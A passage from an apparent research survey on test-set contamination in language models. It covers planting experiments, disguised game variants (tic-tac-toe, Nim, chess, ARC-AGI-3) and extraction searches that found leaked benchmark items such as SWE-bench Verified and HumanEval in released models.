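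A leak's effect also depends on when it appears in training. Wei and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models with all the planted material in one part of the run. Models given the material only in the first quarter had not memorised it by the end, while those given it only in the last quarter memorised more than a model given it throughout. Bordt and colleagues had also found that early leaks fade most, but in their study the effect was strongest for questions spread evenly over training. The difference may come from their design, which scattered copies at random and so rarely put all the copies of a question near the end.

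### Revival after post-training

These results all describe models after pretraining, but people mostly use models that have also been through post-training. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, tracked the effects of leaked test questions through both stages. They started with four base models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and Google's Gemma 3 with 1 and 4 billion. They pretrained two versions of each model on another 25 billion tokens, one with clean text and one with five copies of two test sets in the first 2 billion tokens. The test sets were GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and MBPP (short Python programming tasks).

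The contaminated models scored higher than the uncontaminated ones after training on the test questions, but the gap shrank as training continued on clean text. By the end of pretraining it had nearly vanished, and an evaluator who tested the models at that point would have judged the leak harmless.

Kocyigit and Yildirim then gave both versions of each model the same post-training on clean practice questions of the same kind, and the gap returned. The gap was above 2 points in all but one of the reported comparisons and reached 4 points in one. They conclude that pretraining had hidden the leaked information without erasing it, and that practice on similar questions brought it back. This conclusion fits the scores, but Kocyigit and Yildirim did not look for the information inside the models.

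The researchers compared two kinds of post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce worked solutions token by token. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, sixteen per question in this experiment, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Supervised fine-tuning left a larger gap than reinforcement learning in every model except the smallest.

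The researchers also tested the models on GSMPlus (mathematics) and HumanEval (Python), which they had not planted in the training data, to see whether the contaminated models had become more capable. After fine-tuning, the gap had grown only on the leaked tests, which suggests memorization. After reinforcement learning, it had grown on the other tests too, but by less, so some of the benefit seems to have carried over to new questions.

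Model size had opposite effects under fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Kocyigit and Yildirim subtracted the contaminated model's lead on GSMPlus from its lead on GSM8K. For example, a lead of 4 points on GSM8K and 1 on GSMPlus gives a difference of 3, which is roughly the part of the lead that does not carry over to GSMPlus. In larger models, this difference was larger after fine-tuning but smaller, and sometimes negative, after reinforcement learning.

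These differences are small given the size of the tests. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so when two models each get about half of them right, the paper's formula gives a margin of error of nearly 4 points either way on the difference between their scores. That margin leaves out variation between training runs. The trend with model size is based on only two sizes from each model family. The return of the gap is convincing mainly because it recurs across models and tests. The finding that reinforcement learning produces more general gains is weaker, at least for mathematics, because GSMPlus consists of edited GSM8K questions, and a model could do better on it by remembering the originals.

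Post-training can also weaken a model's memory of test questions. Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their models on MATH's training problems and measured the loss on its test problems. The loss fell in models whose pretraining data had contained fewer than 10 copies of the test and rose in those with more. The heavily contaminated models were forgetting solutions they had memorised, whereas Kocyigit and Yildirim's models had only a weak memory left to recover.

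### One leaked page, several vendors

The simple score model with vendors A, B and C gave every vendor's model the same 8 points from shared exposure. The planting experiments show that the effect would differ between real models. If several vendors collect the same page of test answers, how much each model retains will depend on its size, how much other text it was trained on, when the page appeared in training and what post-training followed.

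Even one vendor's models can differ in this way. Llama 3 70B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, more than ten times the Chinchilla amount for its size. The 405-billion-parameter version was trained on about the same amount of text, only about twice its Chinchilla amount. Going by the smaller experiments, the same page should have left a stronger trace in the larger model.

The effect of leaked test questions also depends on training settings. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, analysed 74 versions of Llama 2 7B that other researchers had fine-tuned, most of them on leaked test questions. They measured how much better each version did on the original questions than on reworded ones, and corrected for the same difference in the clean model. The average effect was 11 points at a low learning rate and 23 points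 at a rate ten times higher, though individual models varied widely.

Suppose three vendors' models are equally able and would each score 60 on a clean test, but all three vendors had the same leaked page in their training data, and it adds 1 point to the first model's score, 6 to the second's and 16 to the third's. An evaluator who sees only the resulting scores of 61, 66 and 76 might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the third vendor had private access to the test. The first model's low score also doesn't show that its vendor's crawler missed the page, and some of the effect might return after another round of post-training.

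Such differences may be modest among released models. Xiao and Cheng ranked 47 public models from many vendors on original and on reworded questions, and no model moved more than three places. One deliberately contaminated model fell 17 places in the same kind of comparison on GSM8K. But the ranking should also stay stable if a leak inflated every model's score equally. Xiao and Cheng's check showed that the comparison also misses models trained on reworded questions.

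### From leaked questions to familiar games

Most of these experiments plant the exact test questions, so they measure item leakage and show little about task familiarity, such as a model's general knowledge of Minecraft. In Wei and colleagues' models, planting questions barely improved accuracy on other questions from the same test, and on one test that accuracy fell.

Training on reworded test questions can also raise scores on test questions the model hasn't seen. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on questions that were worded differently from the test's but needed the same solution. On MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories, training on reworded versions of half the questions raised accuracy by about 20 points on both halves. In a more realistic trial, reworded test questions made up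 only 4 in 10,000 training items, which is the rate the researchers estimate for real training data. They found no MuSR questions in the real data they searched, however. Accuracy on unseen MuSR questions still rose by 10 to 11 points in this trial, both in Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, and in two generations of Alibaba's Qwen. An evaluator who tested both developers' models would have seen a similar improvement in each and might have mistaken it for better reasoning.

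Most of the gains did not extend to related tests. For MuSR this is weak evidence, because the related test was so hard that Olmo 3 scored close to chance on it.

Bordt and Pawelczyk came closest to planting task familiarity. In one of their ten experiments, they added 500,000 artificial school mathematics problems to the training text and then tested the model on new problems of the same kind. It solved 51.5 per cent of five-step problems, compared with 5.8 per cent for an otherwise identical model trained without them. It also did slightly better than that model on problems with more steps than any of the added ones.

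None of these experiments planted the rules, guides and discussions of a game. Forgetting may be much weaker for such material, because people write about a popular game in many places and in different ways. That text is likely to appear throughout a model's training, without a long gap in which the knowledge could fade. It is also unclear how far the results apply to the largest commercial models, since none of the models in these experiments had more than 8 billion parameters. Commercial models' larger size strengthens the effect of a leak, but they also train on far more text, which weakens it. An evaluator doesn't know how many copies of a test a vendor collected or when they appeared in training.

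## Experiments that disguise or change familiar games

Evaluators who cannot control a model's training data can instead change how a familiar game is presented. A model that plays tic-tac-toe well because it memorized positions from web pages should play worse when the same game appears in a form that few pages describe. The change should affect a model much less if it works out each move from the rules. This approach needs no access to training data, and it can detect task familiarity, which the planting experiments mostly left out.

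### Tic-tac-toe as a number game

*Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (Rada and Lisý, 2026) tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and two Chinese developers of open-weight models. Its test platform, PlyBench, has models play simple two-player games in which a computer can calculate the best moves. A move counts as optimal if a perfect player could have chosen it, and PlyBench excludes positions in which every legal move is equally good. Each model played 100 games of each version of tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent, moving first in half of them, and could reason at length before each move.

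The disguises rely on an old puzzle, the magic square:

| 2 | 7 | 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |

Every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, and no other set of three different numbers from 1 to 9 does. Suppose two players take turns claiming numbers, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. Claiming a number is then the same as marking its square in tic-tac-toe. If one player holds 2 and 6, the other must take 7, which blocks the top row. Mathematicians call such games isomorphic because every position and move in one has an exact counterpart in the other, so the best moves correspond too.

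Rada and Lisý used four disguises:

- Hidden: the usual board, with B and W instead of X and O, and no mention of the game's name.
- Sum to 15: the number game.
- Sum to 30: the number game with 5 added to every number, so that players choose from 6 to 14.
- River: a story in which players claim jump lengths from 1 to 9, and the first who can cross a river 15 units wide in exactly three jumps wins.

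The table shows the percentage of moves that were optimal.

| Model | Original | Hidden | Sum to 15 | Sum to 30 | River |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 88.0 | 87.1 | 88.8 | 78.5 | 84.4 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 90.1 | 88.7 | 90.1 | 77.9 | 83.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 92.2 | 92.3 | 96.7 | 97.1 | 95.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.1 | 97.1 | 100 | 99.5 | 99.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.6 | 95.0 | 99.1 | 99.1 | 70.3 |
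| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5 | 100 | 100 | 99.5 | 100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 94.9 | 95.6 | 100 | 98.6 | 72.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 95.7 | 98.2 | 100 | 93.7 | 95.9 |

On average, the nine models chose an optimal move 94.9 per cent of the time in the original game, 97.2 per cent in the sum-to-15 game and 89.0 per cent in the river story. The large declines occurred on different versions for different models. Two of OpenAI's smaller models lost about 10 and 12 points when the target changed to 30. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Qwen lost none on the larger numbers, but lost 25 and 23 points on the river story. The river story had little effect on OpenAI's models, so an evaluator who tested only those would have missed its effect on the others.

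The models did slightly better in the sum-to-15 game than on the ordinary board. Rada and Lisý suggest that this is because the magic square is a famous puzzle that was probably in the models' training data. A disguise can therefore be familiar itself, and adding 5 to every number was an attempt to make this disguise less familiar.

### Seeing through the disguise

A disguise can separate memory from reasoning only if the model does not recognise the game. Rada and Lisý counted how often summaries of the models' reasoning mentioned tic-tac-toe. The table gives the percentages.

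| Model | Hidden | Sum to 15 | Sum to 30 | River |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 83 | 93 | 42 | 48 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 94 | 95 | 54 | 74 |
| GPT-5 mini | 36 | 59 | 58 | 86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 49 | 58 | 44 | 71 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100 | 92 | 26 | 19 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99 | 83 | 41 | 76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98 | 99 | 83 | 98 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 100 | 100 | 63 | 44 |
| GLM-5.2 | 42 | 91 | 28 | 76 |

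These figures are lower bounds, because a model can recognise a game without naming it. GPT-5.4 named tic-tac-toe less often when it saw the actual board with different letters than when it read a story about a river, though the board is unlikely to have been harder to recognise. Perhaps a model has more reason to mention tic-tac-toe when it has to translate a story into the game.

Rada and Lisý accept that their disguises don't cleanly separate reasoning from recall, since a model that recognises the game can use what it remembers about it. They still think the models' mistakes come mainly from poor reasoning during play. Their best evidence comes from the sum-to-30 game, where Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's good play did not seem to depend on recognising tic-tac-toe. It made the best move 99 per cent of the time but named tic-tac-toe in only a quarter of its reasoning summaries.

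The river story fits this account less well. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Qwen and GPT-5 nano named tic-tac-toe least often in it, and they were among the four models that played it worst. Recognizing the game may have helped the other models, or the story may have confused the weaker ones, so that they both played badly and missed the resemblance.

The models also wrote more when the game was disguised, using 1.5 to 4.4 times as many tokens per move for the river story as for the original game. GPT-5.4 went from about 800 tokens to 3,600. Rada and Lisý ran these tests at a high reasoning setting, which left room for the extra text. With less reasoning, GPT-5 nano's score on ordinary tic-tac-toe fell from 88 to 73 per cent, so the disguise might have lowered scores more if the models had reasoned less.

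The drop in score between an original game and its disguised version therefore has two parts:

drop = points from recall that the disguise removes + points lost because the disguise is harder

The invented model from earlier has 60 points of true ability and 8 points from shared exposure, so it scores 68 on the original game. If it always recognises the disguised game and translates it without difficulty, it will score 68 again and the 8 points of inflation will go undetected. If it recognises the game only half the time, it might keep 4 of those points. If confusion from the disguise also lowers its score by 5 points, it will score 59. This 9-point drop is close to the actual inflation of 8 points only by coincidence, because 4 points come from lost recall and 5 from confusion. Models that recognise a game at different rates will also show different drops, even if they had the same exposure.

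Rada and Lisý found much the same with Nim, in which players take stones from piles and, in their version, whoever takes the last stone loses. The winning method is short. A player writes the pile sizes in binary and, until the last few moves, tries to leave an even number of ones in every column. The starting piles of 1, 3, 5 and 7 (001, 011, 101 and 111) already have four, two and two ones in their columns, so the player who moves first loses against perfect play. Rada and Lisý disguised the game by replacing the stones with the brightness of light bulbs, reversing it so that players add stones, or telling a story about four characters escaping across a grid.

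Most models still played almost perfectly. The reversed version was the hardest, and GPT-OSS 120B's score fell from 98.0 to 91.7 per cent on it. GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.2 made almost no mistakes on that version, though they named Nim in less than 76 per cent of their reasoning summaries for it. A model that has learned the binary method can use it in any of the disguised games once it has translated the position, so it could succeed in all of them because it had read the method somewhere.

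One result suggests that familiarity mattered in tic-tac-toe after all. GPT-OSS 120B did worse against an imperfect search program than against a perfect opponent: it drew 68 games instead of 80 and failed to produce a usable move 23 times instead of 8. Rada and Lisý tentatively suggest that a perfect opponent follows well-known lines of play, while a weaker one makes odd moves that lead to positions rarely found in training data.

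### Chess positions that nobody plays

Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, studied odd positions directly. They kept the rules and notation of chess and varied how far each position was from normal play. They made three sets of 500 positions:

- Common positions, which occur in at least 1,000 games in a database of strong players' games.
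- Positions after ten random legal moves by each side, none of them in the database. Much of the usual structure remains, such as pawns near their starting squares.
- Positions with the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares. Many could never arise in a real game.

The models had to recommend a move in each position. The chess program Stockfish measured how much each move worsened the position, in hundredths of a pawn. The study capped this loss at 1,000 and gave illegal moves that maximum. The table shows results for two models at their lowest reasoning settings.

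| | Common | Random moves | Random placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash: average loss | 14 | 207 | 729 |
| Gemini 3 Flash: illegal moves | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6: average loss | 35 | 434 | 830 |
| Claude Opus 4.6: illegal moves | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 showed the same pattern. With little or no reasoning, each proposed illegal moves in at least 70 per cent of the positions with randomly placed pieces, and its legal moves there were no better than random moves. More reasoning reduced GPT-5's average loss per move by 77 per cent in common positions, to 12 points, and by 65 per cent in randomly placed ones, to 299 points (about the value of a knight or bishop).

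The models clearly did worse on unfamiliar positions, but those positions may also be harder. Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge this problem and have no results from human players for comparison. The average losses of Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network program that learned by playing against itself, also varied across the three sets, from 4 to 54. But the program never made an illegal move, and its losses were far smaller than the language models'.

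Pleiss and colleagues regard the illegal moves as their strongest evidence, because the rules are the same in every position, so a player who had learned them should be able to follow them even in an unusual one. The argument is good but not decisive, because the rules can be harder to apply in some positions than in others. In one example with randomly placed pieces, White's king is in check, so only moves that deal with the check are legal. GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning both overlooked the check, a difficulty that most common opening positions don't present.

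Claude's 72 per cent rate of illegal moves is partly a result of the set-up. Anthropic's service requires a limit on the length of answers, and Pleiss and colleagues chose 1,024 tokens. Claude did not follow the instruction to answer only in a fixed format and reached the limit on 200 of the 500 randomly placed positions. The study counted a cut-off answer as illegal if it contained no legal move. Without the cut-off answers, the rate was 54 per cent, though the remaining positions may not be typical.

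The decline also appeared in Google's and Anthropic's models, so it was not specific to OpenAI's data. Shared exposure to chess openings, which are all over the web, would produce the same pattern in every vendor's models, but so would a harder set of positions. Testing a fourth vendor's models would not help distinguish these two explanations.

### Rules without meaningful names

Some researchers give the model complete rules and remove only the words that might remind it of a known game. Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, used a formal language that describes a game as a list of facts and logical rules. In tic-tac-toe, one rule makes a column complete if all three of its rows contain the same symbol. Computer scientists designed the language for programs that must play games they have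 not seen before. The names in a game's description, such as "cell", "capture" or "pacman", don't affect how the game works.

The researchers gave four models the rules of 35 games and a sequence of five moves, and asked for the exact resulting position. This tests whether a model can follow rules, regardless of how well it plays. They then replaced the names in three ways: with numbered placeholders (term1, term2), with unrelated dictionary words such as "chair" and "forest", and with random strings of letters and digits. The table shows the percentage of final positions that were entirely correct.

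| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Dictionary words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.4 | 58.3 | 52.3 | 64.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.1 | 42.7 | 31.3 | 41.1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 38.9 | 8.3 | 1.4 | 7.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.3 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 5.9 |

Świechowski and colleagues call the decline mild and conclude that the models did not need to have seen similar game descriptions in training. This interpretation is reasonable for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which still got more than half of the positions right under every disguise. It is hard to accept for GPT-OSS 120B, which lost about four-fifths of its score with placeholders and nearly all of it with dictionary words. It is also hard to accept for Llama, whose score was already low without the disguises.

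A large drop could occur even if a model was not remembering the game, because meaningful names also make it easier to keep track of what is what. The differences between the disguises support this explanation. All three remove the same information about the game, but dictionary words lowered performance the most, probably because they suggest meanings that conflict with the rules. Świechowski and colleagues think that placeholders are easy to confuse and random strings are easier to tell apart. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the gap between original names and placeholders also grew with the length of the sequence, from 9 points after one move to 18 after ten, as one would expect if the model was losing track of symbols.

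The results for individual games also give little sign that Gemini 2.5 Pro was relying on what it had read about chess. If the names mattered because they reminded models of famous games, replacing them with placeholders should have lowered scores most on chess. Gemini's score fell from 65 to 55 per cent on chess, but it fell from 80 to 15 per cent on Platform Jumpers, a much less famous game. On checkers, it rose from 65 to 90 per cent. These comparisons are rough, because the scores for single games move in steps of 5 points, which suggests that each rests on few test sequences.

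### Scenes and scripts from video games

Another way to look for prior knowledge is to ask models to reproduce parts of a game from memory and check whether those that reproduce more also play better. *lmgame-Bench* (2025), a collection of six video games for testing language models, includes two such checks.

*lmgame-Bench* shuffled the first ten frames of the opening level of Super Mario Bros and asked six models to put them back in order. OpenAI's o3 did best, with 31 per cent accuracy against 9 per cent for random guessing. Models that ordered the frames better also tended to rank higher at playing the game, with a correlation of 0.71 on one measure of ordering (1 is a perfect relationship and 0 is none), but the result was not statistically significant. The paper calls this kind of contamination negligible, which is too strong, because with only six models a correlation has to exceed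 about 0.81 to be significant, so the check could easily have missed a real link.

It also covers only one kind of knowledge. The researchers set aside general facts, such as that a block with a question mark may contain a mushroom, because they don't reveal which frame comes next. But these facts do help a player, and they are what task familiarity means in this game.

The second check used Ace Attorney, a courtroom drama in which the player defends clients by pointing out contradictions between testimony and evidence. Fans have put transcripts of the game online. The researchers asked eleven models to write out the evidence lists and cross-examinations of the first two cases and measured how close the results were to the real scripts. This time, models whose output was closer to the scripts also tended to score higher in the game, with a strong, statistically significant correlation of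 0.77.

Memory could plausibly explain the correlation, because the transcript contains the right contradiction. But more capable models may both remember more text and reason better, which would produce a correlation even if they never used the transcript while playing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reproduced the script about as well as OpenAI's o1 but scored only 6 points in the game, compared with o1's 26, so knowing the script was not enough to score well.

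The researchers then disguised the cases. They replaced the names of people and objects with labels such as "Lawyer 1" and "Evidence A", paraphrased the background and the key contradictions, told the models to forget what they knew about the game, and required a reasoned argument for every action. Among the six models they retested, the correlation between similarity to the script and game score fell from 0.87 to 0.62 and was no longer statistically significant. A correlation of 0.62 is still sizeable, although the paper says that the correlation disappeared. With only six models, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about −0.4 to 0.95, so the true relationship could be nearly as strong as before or absent.

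As further evidence, the paper reports that the models' new ranking matched the quality of their reasoning, as judged by o3, which was also one of the models in the contamination study. The researchers made all their changes at once, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the disguise and how much from the demand for careful arguments.

### Unfamiliar games mistaken for familiar ones

Prior knowledge of games can also cause a model to make mistakes. In Świechowski and colleagues' study, the written rules of a trading game called Farmers don't say that players keep the goods they already hold when they buy or grow another kind. Common sense would fill that gap, but under the rules as written, players lose those goods. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro whether the rules contained mistakes, it pointed out the omission. But when the models had to apply the rules as written,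 they behaved as if the missing parts were there and answered incorrectly.

The ARC Prize foundation found a similar problem in a test designed so that players could not rely on prior knowledge. The test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of 135 handmade games without instructions, so the player has to discover the controls and the goal. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recorded games played by models from OpenAI and Anthropic. AI coding agents searched the models' written reasoning for the causes of failure, and a person checked the findings.

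The models kept explaining the new games as versions of old ones, including Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban, Pong and Breakout. A model would build a complete theory of the game from a small visual resemblance, then waste moves testing it. GPT-5.5 thought one game was Breakout, though its levels depend on combinations of keys. In another, it correctly noticed that its moves were mirrored, but then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle without settling on any of them. Claude Opus 4.7 was more likely to commit to one wrong theory and act on it.

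Mistaken analogies were one of three common kinds of failure. In the most frequent kind, a model noticed what a button did but didn't work out what it was for. In the third, a model completed a level despite misunderstanding the rules, then carried the mistake into the next level. For example, Opus finished the first level of one game while believing that a click teleported its character, then got stuck on the second level, where the real rule mattered.

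ARC Prize infers from the models' written reasoning that the analogies drove their choice of moves. That is plausible, but GPT-5.5 does not show its reasoning in the standard test, so ARC Prize ran it in a special mode that asked it to say how it interpreted each game. That request could have invited comparisons with known games. Still, models from two vendors made the same type of mistake, probably because both had read about the same popular games. Testing both vendors' models would not have shown that the mistake was an effect of prior knowledge, since both scored badly (0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Opus 4.7).

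Those scores are now out of date. When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, the leading models scored below 1 per cent. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 scored about three times as high when it could keep its earlier reasoning from one move to the next and condense long histories. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of one game. GPT-5.5 had mistaken that game for a simulation of sand or a colour-filling puzzle, and no leading model in the official results had got past its first level.

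In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7 per cent in the standard test and 99.9 per cent in a version that preserves its reasoning between moves. The model needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. According to ARC Prize, it turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state. Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100 per cent with preserved reasoning by December.

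Mistaking new games for old ones is therefore not a fixed limit of language models. The July result also suggests that part of the problem was forgetting, since a player who forgets why the last theory failed is likely to guess Tetris again. The new scores come from games that ARC Prize does not publish, so leaked solutions are an unlikely explanation, although material from earlier ARC puzzles does seem to have reached training data. Training on similar games is harder to rule out.

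### Games with no right answer

In tic-tac-toe, an evaluator can compare a model's moves in both the original and the disguised game with perfect play. The prisoner's dilemma has no right answer, so if a model cooperates less when the game looks different, the evaluator can conclude only that the model responds to something other than the payoffs.

A disguised Prisoner's Dilemma can hide the game's name, the story about prisoners or the words for the two moves. For three of the models Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tested, the words for the moves mattered far more than the name. A researcher who removed only the name and the story might have concluded that these models' cooperation was robust.

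The three models' lower cooperation with Circle and Square may not be a purer measure of how they weigh payoffs. A model that ignored the payoffs and picked a shape at random would cooperate half the time, which is close to what two of the three did. A model might also prefer one shape. An evaluator can check for that by swapping which shape means cooperating. If the model chooses Circle as often as before, it is responding to the shape.

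A model can recognise a familiar game from its payoffs even when the wording has changed. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos used payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, which are common in textbooks. Doubling each payoff and adding 2 gives 12, 8, 4 and 2. This doesn't change the choice for a player who only wants a higher average score, but it makes the numbers less recognisable, much as adding 5 disguised the magic square. A model may still recognise the dilemma from the order of the payoffs.

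Recognising the game also has less predictable effects in the prisoner's dilemma than in tic-tac-toe, where correctly remembered strategy can only help. Texts on the dilemma explain both that defecting gives a higher score in a single round and that cooperation can succeed when the same players meet repeatedly. Two models trained on the same texts could recognise the game and act on opposite lessons, depending on their post-training. The wide gap in how often Anthropic's and OpenAI's models cooperate is therefore not evidence that only one company's models recognised the game.

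## Searches for leaked tests in released models

Evaluators can also check whether a commercial model has seen a particular test by searching the finished model for traces of it. The clearest trace is test material that the model writes out without having been given it.

### One coding test, three vendors

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from twelve open-source Python projects. Each problem starts from a real GitHub report of a bug or a missing feature. The model receives the report and the project's code from before the fix, and has to write a fix. Hidden tests check the result. The reports, the original fixes and much discussion of both are public.

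OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a search for leaked test material in OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. An older model, GPT-5, received each problem's identification number, description, original repair and tests, and had 15 turns to get the tested model to reproduce what it had memorized. GPT-5 could change its instructions and questions, and could write the first words of the other model's answer. A judge model rated how much new detail each reply contained. A second judge checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away, and people reviewed the strongest cases.

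All three models reproduced parts of repairs or problem descriptions. Gemini's published example is the most convincing. Given only the identification number, Gemini wrote a close version of the description and the correct repair, including the right line numbers. The repair changes one symbol in each of two username checks.

Claude quoted, word for word, a comment and four lines of code that a fix had deleted. Those lines were in the project's public code before the fix, and the test includes that code anyway. The example therefore shows that Claude had learned the project, but not that it had seen the fix.

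GPT-5.2 received a hint that a login function "shouldn't make a database query when username is None". It gave the right condition, including a check for a missing password that the hint did not mention. OpenAI calls this the exact original repair, but GPT-5.2 put the check a few lines too early, before the code that looks for the username under another name. A good programmer could also have guessed much of the rest.

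GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests require a setting called "edit_only", which the problem description does not specify. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django, the web framework, had added such a setting around version 4.1. The model could have learned this from Django's public release notes, which would be task familiarity rather than item leakage, but the benefit to the score is the same.

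Such knowledge is especially useful on this benchmark because many of its hidden tests are faulty. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 did not solve consistently, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 per cent of them. Some tests reject correct fixes that use a different function name from the original, but a model that has memorised the original fix can still pass them.

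A researcher testing a coding tool on SWE-bench Verified with these three vendors' models would have encountered prior exposure in all of them. OpenAI published examples of leaks but not their rates, so it is unknown how much the exposure would have raised the scores. The examples also come from three different problems, so they don't show whether the models remember the same ones. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro. The same kind of questioning on that test turned up fewer and milder leaks, none of which included a complete fix.

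### Base models that continue the test

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gives rates for downloadable base models from four Chinese vendors (DeepSeek, Tencent, Xiaomi and Baidu) on 20 public tests. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. A base model will normally go on to invent more questions in the same format, but Baidu's model, ERNIE 5.5 Flash, often wrote out the real test's next questions, in order and with the correct answers. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, both Baidu's and Xiaomi's models reproduced a problem with its original misspelling, "examble".

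The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the model wrote the complete question, all its answer options or accompanying text, and the reference answer together. They ignored differences in capital letters and spacing but accepted no paraphrases. For HumanEval, the model had to reproduce the reference program, and a different program that worked did not count. They also excluded the question and solved examples they had given the model, so no part of a matching item had been in the prompt. A match is therefore much stronger evidence of a leak than a model completing a half-finished text, because it can sometimes guess the rest.

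The table shows the percentage of items that leaked on six of the tests.

| Test | DeepSeek | Tencent | Xiaomi | Baidu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 9.1 | 6.7 | 73.8 | 96.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.8 | 5.1 | 4.4 | 80.1 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 85.4 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 34.6 |
| MMLU (57 school and university subjects) | under 0.1 | under 0.1 | 0.5 | 6.9 |
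| WinoGrande (ambiguous pronouns) | 12.7 | 12.6 | 13.8 | 14.4 |

All four models seem to have been exposed to HumanEval, since each reproduced some of it, though to very different degrees. Exposure to OpenBookQA and GPQA looks vendor-specific. This difference would have been hard to detect from the scores alone, since Baidu's model got 98.6 per cent on OpenBookQA, but DeepSeek's got 95.8 without reproducing any items.

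The WinoGrande row is not evidence of leakage, because a model that has just read one sentence of a WinoGrande pair can write the other without having seen it. The two sentences differ in one word and have opposite answers. In one example, Sarah is a better surgeon than Maria, so someone always gets the easier cases, and the answer is Maria. Changing "easier" to "harder" makes the answer Sarah. All four models reproduced about the same share of the WinoGrande items, including the two that reproduced little else.

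### What the leaks were worth

The researchers estimated how much the scores depended on leaked items by taking each model's ordinary test results and marking every leaked item wrong. The table shows the averages over the 20 tests.

| Model | Original score | Leaked items marked wrong | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 | 1.5 |
| Tencent Hy3 preview | 79.86 | 78.55 | 1.3 |
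| Xiaomi MiMo V2.5 | 80.01 | 75.03 | 5.0 |
| Baidu ERNIE 5.5 Flash | 85.17 | 68.55 | 16.6 |
| Mean of the four | 80.7 | 74.7 | 6.1 |

An evaluator who used only Baidu's model would have relied on a score that drops 16.6 points under this rule. Pooling the four vendors' models reduces the loss to about 6 points, and using only DeepSeek's and Tencent's would have reduced it to 1.4. The choice of vendors mattered more here than their number, and an evaluator could not have chosen well without searching the models first. About half a point of each model's loss comes from the WinoGrande matches, which the researchers still marked wrong. Without that penalty, the mean loss across the four models is about 5.5 points.

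Marking leaked items wrong overstates score inflation, because a model would have solved some of them without having seen them. On GSM8K, doing so cuts the score of Baidu's model from 91 to 17 per cent. DeepSeek's model scored 84 per cent on the same test with almost no detected leaks, so 17 per cent is unlikely to be a fair estimate of what Baidu's model could have scored without leaks.

The published figures allow a gentler estimate, which assumes that without the leak the model would have done as well on the leaked items as on the others. On GPQA, Baidu's model answered 76 per cent of the leaked questions correctly and 50 per cent of the rest, which suggests that its score was inflated by about 9 points. Marking the leaked items wrong removes 26 points. The other three models scored between 48 and 51 per cent on the whole test. On OpenBookQA, Baidu's model answered 99 per cent of the leaked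 questions correctly and 97 per cent of the rest. Over all 20 tests, the gentler method lowers its average by only about 1 point.

That estimate is probably too low. If the whole test was in the training data, the model had also seen the questions it did not reproduce, and it may have answered them from memory too. Both methods also miss leaks that the search failed to detect. This can easily happen, as it did with HumanEval+, which has the same 164 problems as HumanEval but more thorough checks and its own reference programs. Baidu's model wrote out the text of 98.8 per cent of these problems but matched the reference program for only 6.1 per cent, so the strict rule left most of its HumanEval+ score intact. When the researchers required only the question to match, the mean loss for the four vendors rose from 6 to 10 points, although short questions are more likely to match without a leak.

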